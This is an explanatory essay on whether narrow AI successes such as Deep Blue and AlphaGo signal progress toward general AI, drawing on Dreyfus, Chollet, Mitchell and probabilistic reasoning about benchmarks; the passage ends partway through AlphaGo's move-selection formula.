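# Does solving a narrow task by a method unlike human thought bring general AI closer?

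## Why success at one task may say little about general intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced mostly one task at a time. Researchers pick something people do, such as playing chess or telling cats from dogs in photographs, decide how to score it, and build a machine that scores well. A task specified in advance with its own measure of success is a narrow task. General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) is a larger goal, a system that can do, or learn to do, most intellectual tasks people can.

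Since the field's early years, researchers have presented success at narrow tasks as progress toward general AI. In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that machines would before long handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the speech in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and replied that success in some areas of intelligent activity gave no reason to expect it in others. Many people have since made a broader version of his objection, arguing that a machine can often do a task by steps unlike those people go through, and so may not use the abilities that make a good human player useful elsewhere.

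Authors define general AI differently. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts two older definitions of AI. For Marvin Minsky, AI meant machines performing tasks that would require intelligence in a human. For John McCarthy, as later paraphrased, it meant machines doing tasks that they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. A chess program meets only Minsky's definition. Chollet sides with McCarthy. He reserves "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks anywhere within human experience, and he treats it as a matter of degree. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, requires the full range of human problem solving, including turning a vague problem into one that can be solved. He rejects the number of solved problems as a sufficient measure, because a pocket calculator can solve a nearly endless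 number of them.

### The argument in steps

The argument against reading much into a narrow success goes roughly like this:

1. People choose a task as a test of intelligence because a person needs general abilities, such as planning, learning and common sense, to do it well.
2. The people running the test hold a machine only to the score. They don't require it to reach the score in the way a person would.
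3. The cheapest route to a high score often leaves the general abilities out.
4. So a high score does not show that the machine has those abilities.
5. In the stronger version, finding the cheap route does not help anyone build those abilities either.

A route to a high score that bypasses the abilities the task was meant to call on is a shortcut.

Intelligence tests often include geometric analogies, in which the test-taker picks the figure that relates to figure C as figure B relates to figure A. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that could answer such questions. According to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the program started from exact measurements of the figures and listed rules that would turn A into B. It then loosened those rules just enough to turn C into each candidate answer, and chose the candidate that needed the least loosening. The psychologist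 Rudolf Arnheim, whom Dreyfus quotes, wrote that people mostly ignore the measurements, notice the overall arrangement, feel confused for a while, and then see the pattern. A child's good score on such questions is some evidence of how the child will cope with other problems. Chollet thinks the program's success is mainly evidence about Evans, who worked out the abstract form of the puzzle himself and wrote the solution as code.

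The argument depends mainly on the premise that a task can be solved by a shortcut that leaves out more general abilities. This is an empirical claim about particular tasks, and some may have no such shortcut. How human the method looks is a separate matter, since a machine could work in a thoroughly alien way and still be good at nearly everything. Roitblat, who doubts that current systems can become general, grants that a general AI would not have to solve problems as people do. So after finding that a machine used a non-human method, one still has to ask whether that method works on anything else.

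People who call a narrow success "progress" may mean that it is a sign that general AI is near, or that it helps to build general AI. Either can be true without the other. A machine may win a game by a trick that gives no evidence of how close general AI is, while the publicity attracts funding for better research. Or a system that already has broad abilities may win a game, which is good evidence of those abilities but adds nothing to them.

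### How much a win should change one's mind

Suppose that before the contest an observer gives a system a 5% chance of having general ability, and thinks that a system with general ability would win 90% of the time. How much a win should change that 5% estimate depends on how likely a system *without* general ability would be to win.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems have general ability, and 45 of those 50 win at a task. If the other 950 win only 1% of the time, they add 9.5 winners, so 45 of 54.5 winners have general ability. Seeing a system win then raises an observer's estimate of the chance that it has general ability from 5% to about 83%. If a shortcut lets the other 950 win 60% of the time, they add 570 winners, so 45 of 615 winners have general ability and a win raises the estimate only to about 7%.

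The observer's starting view and the machine's performance are the same in both cases. The conclusions differ only because of how easy the task is for a system that lacks general ability. This is the estimate people are most likely to get wrong, because most of what they know about chess players or mathematicians comes from human ones. A loss is still informative even when a system could win without general ability. On the 60% assumption, a loss lowers the probability that the system has general ability from 5% to about 1.3%. The same arithmetic works for the hypothesis that general AI is less than ten years away. In either case, the effect of a win depends on how much more likely it would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

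Roitblat argues that it is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, to reason that a generally intelligent machine would pass the test, that this machine passed, and that it is therefore generally intelligent. A student who passes an exam may have known the subject or may have known the answer key. Roitblat concludes that benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with known answers) are of no value for inferring what caused a success. He is right that a success doesn't prove its cause, but it can still be evidence for it. An empty cookie jar is good evidence of who took the cookies if only one person was in the house. In the example above, the inference from 5% to 83% has the form Roitblat calls a fallacy, yet it is sound because, on those numbers, hardly anything except general ability produces a win.

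A test result is hard to interpret when we have not ruled out other explanations for it, and tests made for people are especially prone to this problem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains formally why exams work on humans. It treats an interpretation of a concept, such as the haiku, as a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in a few systematic ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore find a small set of questions, which the paper calls a keystone, that a person can answer Correctly in full only if their interpretation is *f\**. A machine may misunderstand in ways no person does, so a perfect score on the keystone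 does not guarantee that its interpretation is correct. A system has "potemkin understanding" when it answers the whole keystone correctly but its interpretation is not *f\**.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models (neural networks trained to predict text) to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. When asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't show how current models would perform. The comparison also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which may not be true. Neither limitation affects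 the formal point that an exam valid for people is valid for machines only if machines make the same kinds of mistakes.

One remedy is to test the system on many tasks. Suppose again that a system without general ability wins 60% of the time, and that one system wins at ten unlike tasks. Each win multiplies the odds that it has general ability by 1.5, so ten wins raise the probability from 5% to about 75%. This holds only if the ways to win without general ability are independent across tasks. If the developers know all ten tasks in advance and prepare the system for each, the wins have a common explanation and are much weaker evidence. Chollet makes this complaint about test suites that bundle many tasks.

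Real benchmark scores are hard to interpret for a related reason. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models and finds that rankings often agree as closely between benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, as between benchmarks of the same one. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single factor of general intelligence to explain correlations between people's scores on unlike tests. But model rankings would also agree across benchmarks if the better-ranked models had trained on more material resembling all of the tests.

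### The first-step fallacy

Doubts that success at a narrow task brings general AI closer go back to early work on machine translation. In the 1950s, researchers quickly solved many translation problems, and many felt that a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whose report Dreyfus quotes, said afterwards that they had solved the easy problems and that the few remaining ones were very hard. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research over about ten years. By 1963, Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, thought the outlook was grim for anyone still hoping for high-quality, fully automatic translation.

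According to Bar-Hillel, people throughout AI made the mistake of assuming that once a computer could do something a little, getting it to do it well was a matter of technical effort. He thought the step from not doing something at all to doing it a little was much smaller than the step from there to doing it well. The term "first-step fallacy" comes from this criticism and now covers any argument that treats early success as proof of a continuous path to the final goal.

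Bar-Hillel had objected that the researchers were still far from their goal. Dreyfus thought this too lenient, because he suspected that the programs of the 1960s were heading the wrong way. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he wrote that to call something a first step, one needs a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal. He had already illustrated the problem in 1965, using a definition of progress from the researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman: "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus observed, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. (In a later version, which he credited to his brother Stuart, the climber is a monkey.) The climber does get a few metres closer to the moon, but the tree ends, and nothing about climbing it carries over to building a rocket.

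Dreyfus also explained when a success would count as a step toward general intelligence. If people solved analogy problems the way Evans's program did, he allowed, there would be every reason to expect that researchers could improve and generalize the program, because people would be using the same method and do much better. This is a good reason to care whether a machine's method resembles ours. We know from people that a human-like method can lead to general intelligence, but we would need other evidence to expect that of an unfamiliar one.

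His own forecasts have a mixed record. In 1965 he listed natural-language translation and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns among the activities that no digital computer could manage. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists machine translation and image recognition among the things that deep neural networks do, and those networks run on digital computers. He was wrong about what computers could do but closer to right about the direction of research, since these networks owe little to the rule-following programs he was criticizing. They descend from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, a simple neural network that the *New York Times* reported as the embryo of a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how limited perceptrons were. An observer of that time who dismissed all such claims as first-step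 fallacies would have dismissed the ancestor of modern AI along with the dead ends. The fallacy is to treat an early success as proof, and pointing it out does not show that the step leads nowhere.

Mitchell updates the idea in her list of four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of systems that people announced as first steps are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. She argues that the usual obstacle on this supposed continuum is common sense, which people use constantly and rarely notice. Her diagnosis fits a chess computer better than it fits GPT-3, which its makers trained to predict text in general and users then applied to many tasks that nobody had specified in advance. Whether narrow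 intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence may depend on the machine.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet offers a fuller reason why success at one task might not lead to general intelligence. He notes that chess looked like a good test in the 1970s because people use planning, perception, memory and several sorts of learning to play it. The psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell listed these abilities in 1973, and the assumption was that a chess machine would need them all. Someone with those abilities can learn chess and much else, but in the other direction "there is no clear path from the specific to the general." Once developers have set a target score, they will tend to do whatever achieves it, and nobody will notice if the system lacks abilities the score does not measure.

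Chollet describes two ways a program can gain skill at a task without becoming more general. The first is built-in knowledge. An engineer can work out how to solve one type of IQ question and write the solution into a program, which will then do well only on that type of question. Chollet thinks such a program is no more intelligent than a piece of paper with a proof written on it. The second is data. A lookup table could store a huge number of video game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, the program would find the most similar stored one and take the action stored with it. This is learning in a limited sense, since the table fills up from experience and the program can handle situations it has not met exactly. But its ability to generalize depends entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which more data does not change. Adding entries improves its play without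 helping it do anything else. According to Chollet, such a table would be enough to "solve" any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data.

His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top professionals. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

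The lookup table shows that a high score does not require general ability, but it is harder to say how often this matters in practice. No physical computer could hold a table covering every situation in ordinary conversation, so a machine that converses well must compress what it has seen, and its way of doing so may generalize. Chollet says that the dense data a table needs is impractical to collect for problems like driving. In 2019 he judged that deep learning systems in general closely resembled lookup tables, but allowed that their successors might generalize better. He proposed that researchers check this by measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

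### What a success leaves behind

Chollet concludes that solving a task with unlimited knowledge or data "does not bring us any closer" to general AI. The lookup table alone doesn't establish this, because a machine that lacks general ability can still help people build one that has it. Whether it does depends on carry-over, meaning what the success contributes to other tasks, which could come from the system, the method or the resources.

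A system carries over to other tasks if the same machine can do them, as it stands or with further training, and a method carries over if people can use it to build machines for them. A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows that two methods can solve the same task but differ in how widely they apply. Two opposite corners are cut off a chequerboard, leaving 62 squares, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board exactly. A computer could find that they can't by trying every arrangement. It could also use the fact that opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, while every domino must cover one of each. The exhaustive search has to start again for a larger board, but the colouring argument covers boards of every even size, and mathematicians use it on many other tiling problems.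 Someone who saw only the answer could not tell which method the computer had used.

The loosest category is resources, meaning the knowledge, money and hardware that a success attracts. They can carry over even when the project fails. The translation research of the 1950s and 1960s did not deliver translation, but Dreyfus credits it with a much deeper knowledge of how complicated syntax and meaning are. Resources can also shrink, so a narrow success that people oversell can set general AI back, at least for a time. Mitchell describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs bring rapid funding, progress stalls, and the whole field loses funding in an "AI winter". When she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

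### Moving the goalposts

Many AI researchers explain this scepticism differently. They think critics keep changing the standard for intelligence, so that no achievement could ever satisfy them. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that every time a machine does something people had considered a mark of intelligence, critics say "that's not thinking". This pattern is known as the AI effect. Reed, whom Chollet quotes alongside McCorduck, points to a double standard: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

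Chollet answers that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and the ability to learn chess is useful for learning many other things, so we are right to infer intelligence from human skill. But programmers supplied the chess program's skill, so its play shows their intelligence. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

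The probability example suggests a way to judge between the two sides. An observer may sincerely believe that only a system with general ability could win at a task. If a machine then wins by a simpler method, the observer has learned that the task doesn't require general ability, and is right to stop treating it as a test. According to Roitblat, Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. He was wrong about chess, and it isn't evasive to correct that mistake after a machine has won.

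But the correction has to rest on what the machine did. A critic who lowers the value of every test once a machine passes it, without finding that the machine took a shortcut, is no longer responding to evidence. Understanding how the machine works is not enough to justify the correction either, because someone might also come to understand how a generally intelligent machine works. Critics can avoid the charge of ignoring evidence by saying in advance what would change their minds. Dreyfus came close to doing so in 1965. He offered riddles, translation and the recognition of distorted patterns as the kind of milestone that machines would have to reach, and he predicted that reaching them would take a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That phrase, which he borrowed from the mathematician Claude Shannon, describes neural networks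 fairly well.

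## Chess: Deep Blue won by searching

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, thought that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought that any programs that did would be "programs of general intelligence", and that one of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

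On 11 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else. The result reminded the computer scientist Ernest Davis of Hofstadter's passage, and in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* he writes that the prediction had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. But it was a natural guess for anyone who knew only how people play.

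### How strong players find a move

In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than the strong club players, but he found little difference in how many moves the two groups examined or how far ahead they looked. Later studies found that stronger players do search somewhat more, but players still examine very few positions by a computer's standards. Newell, Shaw and Simon put the total at well under 100 per move.

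De Groot suspected that the difference lay in what players noticed before they began to calculate. He let them look at a position for a few seconds and then asked them to set it up from memory. Grandmasters did this perfectly, and weaker players did much worse. This might only have meant that grandmasters have better memories, so in 1973 William Chase and Simon added a control. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions of about 25 pieces for five seconds each. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. With pieces scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three remembered only a few.

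So the master's memory was specifically for arrangements that occur in chess. Chase and Simon noticed that players put pieces back in quick bursts separated by pauses, and that the pieces in a burst were usually related, as when one defended another. They concluded that a master remembers a handful of familiar groups, while a beginner has to remember individual pieces. Masters' mistakes fit this explanation too. The chess master Eliot Hearst, whom Dreyfus quotes in *What Computers Can't Do*, observed that when a master misplaces a piece, it often ends up on a square that would be very desirable in that type of position.

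Recognizing patterns, learning from thousands of games and knowing what to ignore are useful far beyond chess.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described two kinds of program. A "Type A" program examines every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to a fixed depth. A "Type B" program examines only promising moves, as a person would, and can follow them further.

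Both kinds need a way to score a position when the look-ahead stops. This is the evaluation function, *e*. A simple one adds up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Better ones also give credit for things like a safe king. The program then works backwards from these scores by a rule called minimax. The value *V* of a position *p* is:

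- *e*(*p*), if the look-ahead stops at *p*
- the highest *V* among the positions that White can move to, if it is White's turn
- the lowest *V* among the positions that Black can move to, if it is Black's turn

Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the look-ahead stops there. The table gives the score after each reply, with higher scores better for White.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
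|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +6 | +2 | −2 |
| C | +5 | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Move B could lead to +6, the best score in the table, but only if Black replies badly. Black's best reply leaves White at −2, so the program plays A, which guarantees at least +1.

The program can reach the same answer without scoring all nine positions. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −2, so B is worth at most −2 and the program can skip the other two replies. The reply that rules out C comes last, so the program has to score all three. That makes seven positions in all, but it would have been five if the program had tried Black's best reply to C first. This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that White can already guarantee, beta is the corresponding limit for Black, and the program abandons any line that falls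 outside them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Newell and Simon, John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno came up with the idea independently.

Nothing in this procedure resembles recognizing a pattern or forming a plan. The difficulty is the number of positions to score. The essay *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* assumes about 20 legal moves in a typical middle-game position, which is on the low side. Looking three ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player) then requires scoring 8,000 positions. Five ply requires 3.2 million and seven ply 1.28 billion. A computer 400 times faster can look only two ply further. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta reduces a six-ply search from 64 million scores to about 16,000, so the same computer can look roughly twice as far ahead. But the number of positions still grows exponentially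 with depth, and the program misses anything beyond the last ply. The essay shows a position that White wins easily with a ten-move manoeuvre, which a simple Type A program will not find.

### What Deep Blue added

Deep Blue was mostly a very fast program of this kind. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in a 2002 paper. It ran on an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 special chips that generated chess moves and evaluated positions in hardware. Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) says one chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At that speed the 480 chips could have searched about a billion, but it is hard to divide an alpha-beta search without some processors waiting or doing useless work. The designers measured an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the 1997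 match. Other accounts give 200 million, and The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) gives a peak of 330 million. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, estimates that Kasparov considered two positions a second.

In three minutes Deep Blue could search every line of play about 12 ply deep, or six moves by each side, and considerably deeper along lines with checks, captures and other forcing moves. Its evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features of a position, each with its own weight. The team set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, and added features to address known weaknesses in computer play. Deep Blue also had a book of prepared opening moves and a database of solved endgames.

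An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The 1997 version won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. It won the last game in 19 moves after a knight sacrifice that came from its opening book, though it looked like inspired judgement. So a fair amount of human chess understanding did go into the machine, but people had worked it out beforehand, and only for chess.

### Zeroing in and counting out

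Dreyfus had described the difference between these ways of playing 25 years earlier. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he discussed a player who, thinking aloud, says that one of his opponent's rooks is undefended and then works out how to attack it. Dreyfus called working out the attack "counting out", which means going through possible moves one by one. He thought the player noticed the rook by "zeroing in", a different process in which the whole board makes one area look interesting, much as a person who knows a house sees its front as having a house behind it.

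One might answer that the player had unconsciously counted out thousands of possibilities before he noticed the rook. Dreyfus replied by asking why the player would stop at the rook and continue slowly and consciously if the unconscious counting was so fast and accurate. If it wasn't, he asked, what would the player gain by switching to a conscious version of the same thing? MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, once spent fifteen minutes considering 26,000 alternatives during a tournament game. A person could have considered 100 or 200 in that time. MacHack found an excellent move, but Dreyfus took the gap as a sign that people were doing something different.

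From this he concluded that a machine that could not zero in would have to count out, and would get stuck as the number of possibilities grew exponentially. In 1972 he thought that MacHack had reached "a point of saturation", and that this was to be expected given the limits of digital computers.

The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert had already attacked this reasoning in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He argued that our impression of how our own minds work doesn't tell us how a machine has to work to get the same result, or even much about our brains. One example was Samuel's checkers program, which played well without any attempt to think like a person. To Papert, its scientific value was in showing that a very simple algorithm could sometimes match what looked like holistic, intuitive human thought. He also complained that Dreyfus treated "can computers play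 chess?" as a yes-or-no question and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert had also arranged for Dreyfus to play the chess program MacHack, which beat him.

Papert was right about the machine's prospects. MacHack considered 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes, or about 29 a second. Deep Blue considered 126 million a second, more than four million times as many, and counting out at that speed was enough to beat the world champion. Dreyfus argued that people don't play by counting out, and wrongly concluded from this that counting out wouldn't work.

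He was largely right about how people play, though. The recall experiments support his view that masters see organized patterns where beginners see separate pieces, and no brute-force program ever led to a rival explanation of human play. The experiments don't confirm his suspicion that pattern recognition is beyond digital computers, and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017, relies heavily on learned judgements of positions. He and Papert also disagreed less than their tone suggests about what a chess machine would prove. Papert wrote that a program that does just one thing well is at best like an "idiot savant", and that general intelligence would need a large system with a great deal of knowledge.

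### Positions that engines misjudge

Since Deep Blue won by a method unlike human thought, one would expect it and its successors to have different weaknesses from human players, and chess players have long collected examples. In one position composed in the early 1990s, Black has a large advantage in material, but a solid wall of white pawns keeps his pieces out, so White can draw by moving his king back and forth. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, played White and lost because it captured a rook with a pawn, which opened the wall.

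The physicist Roger Penrose's institute published an even stranger position in 2017. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, which puts him 29 points ahead by a simple count. But Black's queen, rooks, king and pawns are jammed in a corner and can't move, and his bishops can move only on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, so as long as his king stays on light squares too, Black can never attack anything. A player who notices the colours of the squares can see this without calculating further, but chess engines (programs that choose moves and score positions) gave Black a winning advantage.

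The mistake comes from the search. Each bishop move leads to another position where Black is still far ahead on points. The game is a draw because neither side can ever make progress, but under the rules that only becomes official after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 ply away. A person can replace all those moves with one general argument about square colours, like the one that settles the domino puzzle.

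An engine that scores such a position wrongly may still play it correctly, because it rates moving the king above the alternatives. The wrong score loses the game only when the program rates a move that breaks the blockade even higher, as Deep Thought did. Positions like these are also rare, and their composers chose them to make computers fail, so they are weak evidence of who would win a match. But they do show that a program can beat every human at chess while lacking an ability that amateurs have.

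Engines have since improved, and many now evaluate positions with neural networks, but the weakness has persisted. In 2023, 26 years after Deep Blue's win, Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AlphaZero on puzzles that are hard for computers, including positions by Penrose. The ordinary version of AlphaZero was already far stronger than any human player, but a group of variants they had trained to play in different styles solved twice as many of the puzzles.

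### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, was unhappy with computer chess for another reason. In the 1960s the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap and breeds quickly. On this view, AI researchers shouldn't care about chess results for their own sake, any more than geneticists care about fruit flies. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review that *Science* published a month after the match, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, in which case there would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

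His complaint was specific. He listed things that human players do and that programs would need for problems harder than chess:

- People consider only the more promising moves. Early programs did this too, but around 1969 programmers found that they got better results by examining every move, since the early programs sometimes discarded good ones. (McCarthy later heard that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.)
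- People who have found that a move is bad don't keep reconsidering it in similar positions. An early Soviet program could reject moves by analogy in this way. Programmers abandoned that as well, and the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.
- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, think about each, and then consider how they interact. Chess programs treated the board as a whole.

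To show why the last one matters, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but a program that worked like Deep Blue would face too many possible moves to search deeply.

McCarthy made the same complaint in the abstract of a talk, calling computer chess "more of a sport than a vehicle for science". Funding was part of the problem. He told an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's work on checkmating combinations would help with recognizing complex patterns in general. The official agreed but asked that the student's dissertation not mention the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that large companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. He proposed tournaments with strict limits on computation, for example one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers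 would have to compete on ideas.

It is hard to say how much science the field missed, because attempts to program chess the human way went badly. The most famous was by Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer. According to *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, his program looked for weaknesses in the opponent's position and organized attacks on them. It found the winning combination from his 1938 game against José Raúl Capablanca, which a strong commercial program of the mid-1990s missed. But it also overlooked checkmates in two moves. When his team added a rule for those, it failed to take undefended pieces, and when they fixed that, something else went wrong. Botvinnik was used to explaining chess to very good players, who didn't need to be told such things.

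So programmers who switched to brute force weren't turning down a working alternative. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has since cited their success as a leading example of general methods with more computation beating methods built on human expertise. But their success doesn't refute McCarthy's point. He wanted researchers to use chess to find out how to discard moves safely or divide up a problem, and a program can win without being able to do either.

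### What carried over

Very little of Deep Blue carried over to other tasks. Its chips handled chess positions and moves, and its 8,000 features described things like pawns and open files. To make it play even checkers, the team would have had to replace nearly everything specific to chess. Deep Blue also didn't learn from its games, so it had no learning ability that anyone could have applied to another task. IBM retired it after the match.

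Alpha-beta, the search method Deep Blue used, isn't specific to chess. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes programs for chess, checkers and Othello that all combined a search function with an evaluation function. But the method needs exact rules, two opponents with opposite interests, and a quick, fairly accurate way to score unfinished games. Most problems that people face, such as running a shop or writing a letter, have none of these. The method also couldn't handle Go, where McCarthy counted up to 361 moves in a position, compared with about 40 in chess. The programs that eventually succeeded at Go had to search in another way. Minimax and alpha-beta were already decades old in 1997, so Deep Blue's win mainly confirmed how far they could go with enough hardware.

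The know-how that came out of the project was mostly about building fast chess machines. The team learned how to spread a search over hundreds of chips, and Hsu thought in 1999 that a redesigned chip, running at 30 million positions a second, might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Ordinary computers reached that level without special chips. Writing in *Science* two decades after his defeat, Kasparov noted that a chess app on a smartphone could be stronger than Deep Blue. Chess programs improved greatly after 1997 but still only played chess, which is good evidence against the idea that chess skill lies on a path to general intelligence.

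Plaat writes that after the match, the AI community's attention moved from chess to Go, where the method used in chess failed and people had to find new ones. Prompting this shift was probably the most useful thing Deep Blue did for AI outside chess, though it did so by solving the old problem, and researchers had been working on Go before 1997.

The win was almost no evidence that general AI was near, since everyone involved knew how the machine worked and that it had no general ability. It showed instead that chess doesn't require the general abilities that people bring to it. In terms of the earlier probability example, observers had put the chance of winning without general ability near 1%, but the chance was actually high for anyone with enough fast chips.

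In 1979 Hofstadter expected the first unbeatable chess program to prefer poetry, but he later changed his view of what such a machine would mean. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in an excerpt from a profile in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He says it doesn't tell us how people play or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He is right that Deep Blue explains little about Kasparov, but his 1979 prediction is a reason to think that the win was informative. He had thought hard about minds and machines and was still wrong about what chess requires, and it took a machine that only played chess to settle the question.

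## Go: AlphaGo combined trained networks with search

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, yet in 2015, 18 years after Deep Blue's win, the best Go programs available played only about as well as strong amateurs.

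### Why Deep Blue's approach failed in Go

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves for a typical Go position, against about 35 in chess. At Deep Blue's average speed, scoring every position four ply ahead would take about a hundredth of a second in chess and half a minute in Go. Five ply would take more than two hours in Go. Alpha-beta pruning would shorten these searches, but a fight between two groups of stones can take dozens of moves to settle.

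A faster computer would not have been enough, because minimax also needs an evaluation function. Counting the pieces gives a rough one in chess, but in Go every stone is worth the same. A position's value depends on whether each group will survive and how much of the board around it the player will end up controlling, which may stay unclear for another hundred moves. Nobody had found a formula that judged these well.

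In 2006 Go programmers partly solved this problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, where it is easy to see who has won. It then concentrates on the moves that have led to the most wins. Plaat recalls that the method upset researchers used to minimax because it deliberately leaves some moves unexamined, yet it worked much better in Go. But the play in these quick games was poor, so they gave only a rough idea of who was ahead.

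### Training the networks

AlphaGo, which the Google-owned company DeepMind built, kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network predicts who will win from that position.

The team first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players. They used about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played on an online server, and adjusted the network to give a higher probability to the move the player had chosen. On positions it had not trained on, its top choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best result from other groups.

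A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made every move it had played a little more probable if it had won and a little less probable if it had lost. This rule is crude because a winner also plays bad moves, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. After about 1.3 million games, which took a day, the new network beat the original more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program. Pachi simulated 100,000 games before each move, while the network did not look ahead.

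The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and have the same winner, so the network could predict the winner by recognizing the game. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. It had become something like the lookup table that Chollet warns about. The team fixed this by generating 30 million new positions through self-play, each from a different game. The errors were then nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

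### Choosing which move to explore

On each of its turns, AlphaGo runs many simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a path of moves through the tree of positions examined so far. When the path reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there with the value network and by playing one quick game from it to the end, and averages the two results. It then updates its records for every move along the path.

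At each step down the tree, the simulation takes the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*,*a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*,*a*) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to *a*)

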